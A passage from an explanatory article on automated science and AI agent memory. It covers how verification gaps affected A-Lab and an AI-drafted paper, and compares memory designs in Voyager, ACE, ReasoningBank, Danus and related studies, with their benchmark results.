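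However, the system checks whether an experiment meets its requirements separately from choosing the best program. A program needs only a higher score and a pass from the evaluator to replace the current best, even if it fails some of the requirements. Designers who rely on those requirements should make them a condition for selection, as AIM does by having its auditor discard invalid results.

The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper from the backpropagation project after human researchers had checked and edited it. The draft said that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on certain control tasks. The researchers added statistical tests, found that the results were comparable, and changed the claim to "on par". They also removed several citations that did not support the text. Before submission, they deleted about 11% of the draft and added text equal to about 18% of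 its length. The automatic checks reduced the work of verification, but people still had to correct one of the paper's main claims.

### A-Lab and the reading of X-ray patterns

Researchers can rerun an experiment on a computer in minutes. But *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is "slow, costly, and partially informative". The same is true in chemistry, where an instrument often gives only indirect evidence of what a sample contains.

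A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, became the best-known example. In *Nature* in 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, from a list of 58 targets. Software suggested recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and placed the products in an X-ray machine. Machine-learning models then compared each X-ray pattern with the pattern expected for the target. If the sample seemed to contain too little of the target, the system tried another recipe.

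Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined the products in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had misread real X-ray patterns. The most common problem, which they said affected about two-thirds of the claimed discoveries, concerned the arrangement of atoms. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random, and the result may be a known substance. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

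The A-Lab team defended its work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns more thoroughly. This weakens the claim of 41 new compounds, which depended on the lab's own analysis, but does not undermine the robots' work.

To settle the dispute, the laboratory needed a different check, such as an expert's analysis or a second kind of measurement. If it had just repeated the syntheses, the same software would probably have made the same errors on the new patterns. There were only 41 claimed successes, so specialists could have examined every one before publication, even if they could not have kept up with the robots during the search.

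## Voyager and what an agent should remember

If an agent stores a misread result, as A-Lab's software could have done, the mistake can affect later experiments. But an agent with no memory has to solve the same problem each time it comes up. Designers therefore need rules for what an agent may store, how much it should trust each entry, and when to delete one.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, was an early attempt to build up a useful memory. Minecraft players gather materials and make tools, which let them gather better materials. GPT-4 controlled the game character by writing short programs, and the system saved working programs in a searchable skill library.

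### One skill from proposal to reuse

One of the paper's examples is a program named `mineCobblestone`. Suppose GPT-4, which also chooses the tasks, proposes mining eight blocks of cobblestone based on the character's belongings and past tasks. The system searches the library for the five most relevant skills, including `craftWoodenPickaxe` from an earlier task, and adds them to GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then writes a program that checks for a wooden pickaxe, calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there isn't one, looks for stone and mines eight blocks.

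The game runs the program and returns any errors. A separate call to GPT-4, the critic, then judges from the character's state whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 revises the program using the errors and the critic's advice. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system lists the task as failed and moves on.

If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 describes the program in a few sentences, and the system indexes the program by the description's meaning. When a later task needs a furnace, which takes eight cobblestone to make, the new program can call `mineCobblestone` in one line. In a test of 309 searches, the five skills returned included the right one 96.5% of the time.

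The critic is a weak verifier. It is given a list of the character's belongings after the program has run, but not before. In one example in its instructions, a piece of rotten flesh counts as proof that the character killed a zombie, so flesh left over from an earlier fight would pass too. The critic also made false rejections, such as failing to recognise string as evidence of a defeated spider. To limit these problems, the researchers told GPT-4 not to propose tasks that the critic can't confirm from the character's state, such as placing torches.

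### What the library and the critic contributed

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times with the library and three times without. They also moved the character, with no belongings, to a new world and tested whether skills from the old world still helped. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds in the successful runs.

| Task | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| First stone tool | 11 | 9 |
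| First iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| First diamond tool | 102 (one run of three) | Never |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
| Golden sword, new world | 18 | 30 |
| Compass, new world | 18 | 26 |

The library made little difference with simple tools but helped with complex ones, which can reuse more earlier work. It also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all four new-world tasks without the library but completed three of them at least once with it. With only three runs each, the smaller differences could be chance.

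Removing the critic cut the number of different items Voyager found by 73%. That drop can't be attributed to bad skills alone, because the critic also advises on repairs and decides when to move on. Without the critic, the system spent four rounds on every task, even when the first program worked.

### Four kinds of memory

Voyager's library holds programs that passed a check. Agents can also store other material, which deserves different levels of trust.

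| Stored material | What the agent can rely on | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | The recorded events took place | Tracing errors and checking lessons |
| Checked results | Whatever the check established | Building blocks for later work |
| Failed attempts | This attempt failed under these conditions | Avoiding repeats |
| Lessons written by a model | Nothing, until other evidence supports them | Suggestions about what to try |

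Logs are the most faithful record, but they are too long to put in every prompt. The record of a failed attempt can be completely reliable, like a stored counterexample in program synthesis. The explanation for a failure is less reliable because a model usually has to infer it. An agent that fails to prove a lemma may have used the wrong method, or the lemma may be false. If the agent used the wrong method but notes that the lemma is false, it may later abandon a true lemma.

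### How a false entry spreads

Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital records by writing database queries. A manager asks how many patients came in last year, and the agent counts admissions, so anyone admitted twice counts twice. The query runs without errors, a lenient judge accepts it, and the system stores it. The next question is about patients in March. The agent retrieves the old query because the two questions are similar, copies the query's structure and repeats the mistake. The memory now contains two faulty queries, and the agent may retrieve both for the third question.

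Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this tendency experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They tested three agents using GPT-4o-mini, one that queries hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies network attacks. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four storage rules.

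| Storage rule | Hospital queries (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what agrees with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding everything to memory was worse than adding nothing, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. The last rule simulates a human reviewer who always knows the answer, so most real systems would do worse.

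When a model approved new records, the driving score fell but the hospital score nearly doubled. The hospital agent added 1,781 records under this rule but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records must have been faulty. Even a flawed memory can evidently be better than 100 fixed examples.

To test whether errors spread through memory, the researchers reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Under the two looser rules, the gap between the normal and corrected versions widened as the agent worked, but under the strictest rule it closed.

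A rough calculation shows how much depends on the check. Let m be the number of later tasks that retrieve a false record, c the chance that such a task copies the mistake, and f the chance that the copy passes the check. Each false record then leads on average to

m × c × f

new ones. In the hospital test with model approval, the agent retrieved each record about five times on average. If m = 5, c = 0.4 and f = 0.8, each false record produces 1.6 more, so the errors multiply. If a better check lowers f to 0.2, each produces 0.4, and the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, false records in total. The values of c and f are only illustrative.

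### Deleting by use and by results

Xiong and colleagues also tested two ways of removing records. One deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period. The other deletes records that the agent has retrieved at least five times if the tasks that used them went badly. The judge that admitted records also scored those tasks.

| Judge | Deletion rule | Hospital queries | Driving | Network attacks |
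|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Correct answers | Rarely used | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Correct answers | Poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| A model | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| A model | Rarely used | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| A model | Poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

Deleting rarely used records shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and never lowered a score by more than 1.5 points. Deleting records based on the results they led to raised all three scores when the judge had the correct answers. One reason is that a correct record can still be a poor example for tasks that only look similar. When the judge was a model, the same rule lowered the network score by 7.6 points, probably because the judge made mistakes that caused useful records to be deleted.

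Neither rule undoes the spread of an error. By the time the agent has used a false query five times, it may have stored several copies, and deleting the original doesn't remove them.

### When rewriting destroys memory

Memory can also lose correct information. Some systems have a model rewrite all their notes after each task, and the model may condense them too much. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks using apps such as email. After 60 steps, one agent's notes contained 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

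Rewriting worked well, however, in the theorem prover AxProverBase, where each page of notes covered a single theorem, so the danger probably grows with the amount of material.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, ACE, keeps the notes as a list of short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model call extracts lessons and another turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so a model never rewrites the whole list. The system also merges entries that mean nearly the same thing. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the average of two success measures was 53.3% without notes, 56.9% with ACE but without entry-by-entry edits, and 70.3% with the full method.

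The list still depends on good feedback. On a financial document labelling task, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without notes and 78.3% with notes based on correct answers. The researchers then deliberately inserted harmful lessons. The score fell only to 76.1% when one update in five was harmful, but to 66.7% when every update was. In a separate test on the same task, no harmful lessons were inserted, but the system wrote its lessons without access to correct answers and scored 67.3%. These lessons therefore did almost as much damage as harmful updates at every step, although the two tests added lessons at different stages. On AppWorld, the agent improved without correct answers because running its code gave it reliable signs of success or failure.

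A list that only grows causes a different problem. *GenericAgent* (2026) points out that irrelevant text competes for a model's attention, and that models are worse at using information in the middle of a long prompt. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on the financial notes from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, accuracy stayed at about 78%.

### Storing failures as warnings

When Xiong and colleagues' agents stored everything, they kept failed attempts as examples to follow, whereas ReasoningBank stores them as warnings. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. Another model call extracts useful strategies from a success or pitfalls from a failure, and the system adds them to memory. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with other kinds of memory on WebArena, a set of tasks on shopping sites,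 forums and other websites.

| Memory (% of tasks completed) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Records of whole attempts | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines from successful attempts | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank did best with all three models. Its entries cover failures, which the routines don't, but they also differ in form, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Errors by the judge are also a particular risk here, because they can turn a warning into a recommendation.

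In another version, the agent tried each task five times and compared the attempts before writing lessons. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to 51.8%. Comparing attempts at the same task makes it easier to see which choice mattered, but this version also used much more computing power.

### Danus: a shared record with revocation

A memory shared by several agents can spread a mistake to all of them. Danus, a system for research mathematics (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), limits this risk by storing proved claims separately from everything else. A main agent plans the search while three to nine workers prove small claims in parallel. A model verifier that keeps no memory of earlier submissions checks each proof. If the verifier approves a proof, the claim enters a fact graph along with its proof and links to the facts it relies on.

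Plans, dead ends and counterexamples go into a second shared memory, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes as "shared, not truth". The main agent can't add facts to the graph, so its guesses can't enter as proved claims. When it summarises a stalled line of work, it has to say whether the method failed or there is evidence against the claim itself.

The links let Danus revoke a false fact and everything that depends on it. In one project, human experts found that a cited paper defined "nilpotent" incorrectly and that the error had entered the proof. Danus revoked 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof from the 687 facts left in the graph. The verifier had missed the error because it assumes that cited papers are correct.

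The largest project concerned matroids, abstract structures that generalise independence in geometry. Seven workers spent about five days on it and produced 3,157 facts, of which the final theorem needed 664. Rethlas, which keeps the whole proof in one document, failed on the same problem three times with the same worker and verifier models as Danus. But Danus also had parallel workers, a planner and advice from GPT-5.5 Pro, so the result doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

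A proof with so many parts needs a very accurate verifier. If each of the 664 facts had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be 0.999^664, or about 51%. Liu and colleagues report very few verifier errors, but the experts' final checks covered the finished papers, so they could have missed mistakes in facts those papers didn't use.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, rather than a model's approval, to check every proof in a similar graph. One of its proofs has 108 auxiliary claims. The agents keep lessons separately, along with the checks that support them, and save useful findings before the system shortens their history. On a test of 248 theorems, Turing Agent scored 2.4 percentage points above Claude Code with one model and 4.0 points below it with another. These results are not clear evidence that its memory improves proof-writing.

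### Rules for admission, origin, re-checking and deletion

An agent should store an attempt as an example to copy only after it passes the strongest check available, since Xiong and colleagues' agents did worse when they stored everything. If the only judge is a model, designers should first compare the growing memory with a fixed one, because storing the attempts a model approved helped the hospital agent but harmed the driving agent. Failures can also be stored if they are clearly labeled, though the evidence for this is weaker because ReasoningBank's comparison changed several things at once.

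Each entry should record the run that produced it, the check it passed and the earlier entries it used. The hospital agent could then find every query that copied a faulty one. The evidence for this rule is mainly Danus's single large repair, which had no comparison run without the links.

A system should recheck an entry whenever a model rewrites it or combines it with others. In one Danus project, the draft paper misstated a key lemma although the stored facts were sound, and the verifier caught the error only because it read the whole draft. Notes that have no formal check need a different test, such as running a few sample tasks before and after each major rewrite. This would immediately reveal a sharp drop in performance like the one on AppWorld, and the system could restore the old version.

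An agent can move rarely used entries to an archive, which keeps them out of prompts but available for tracing errors. Deleting entries because of poor results is safe only with a reliable judge, as the network agent's scores of 67.7% and 53.1% show. Xiong and colleagues' longest test covered 2,392 tasks, so it is still unclear how well these deletion rules would work for an agent that runs for years.
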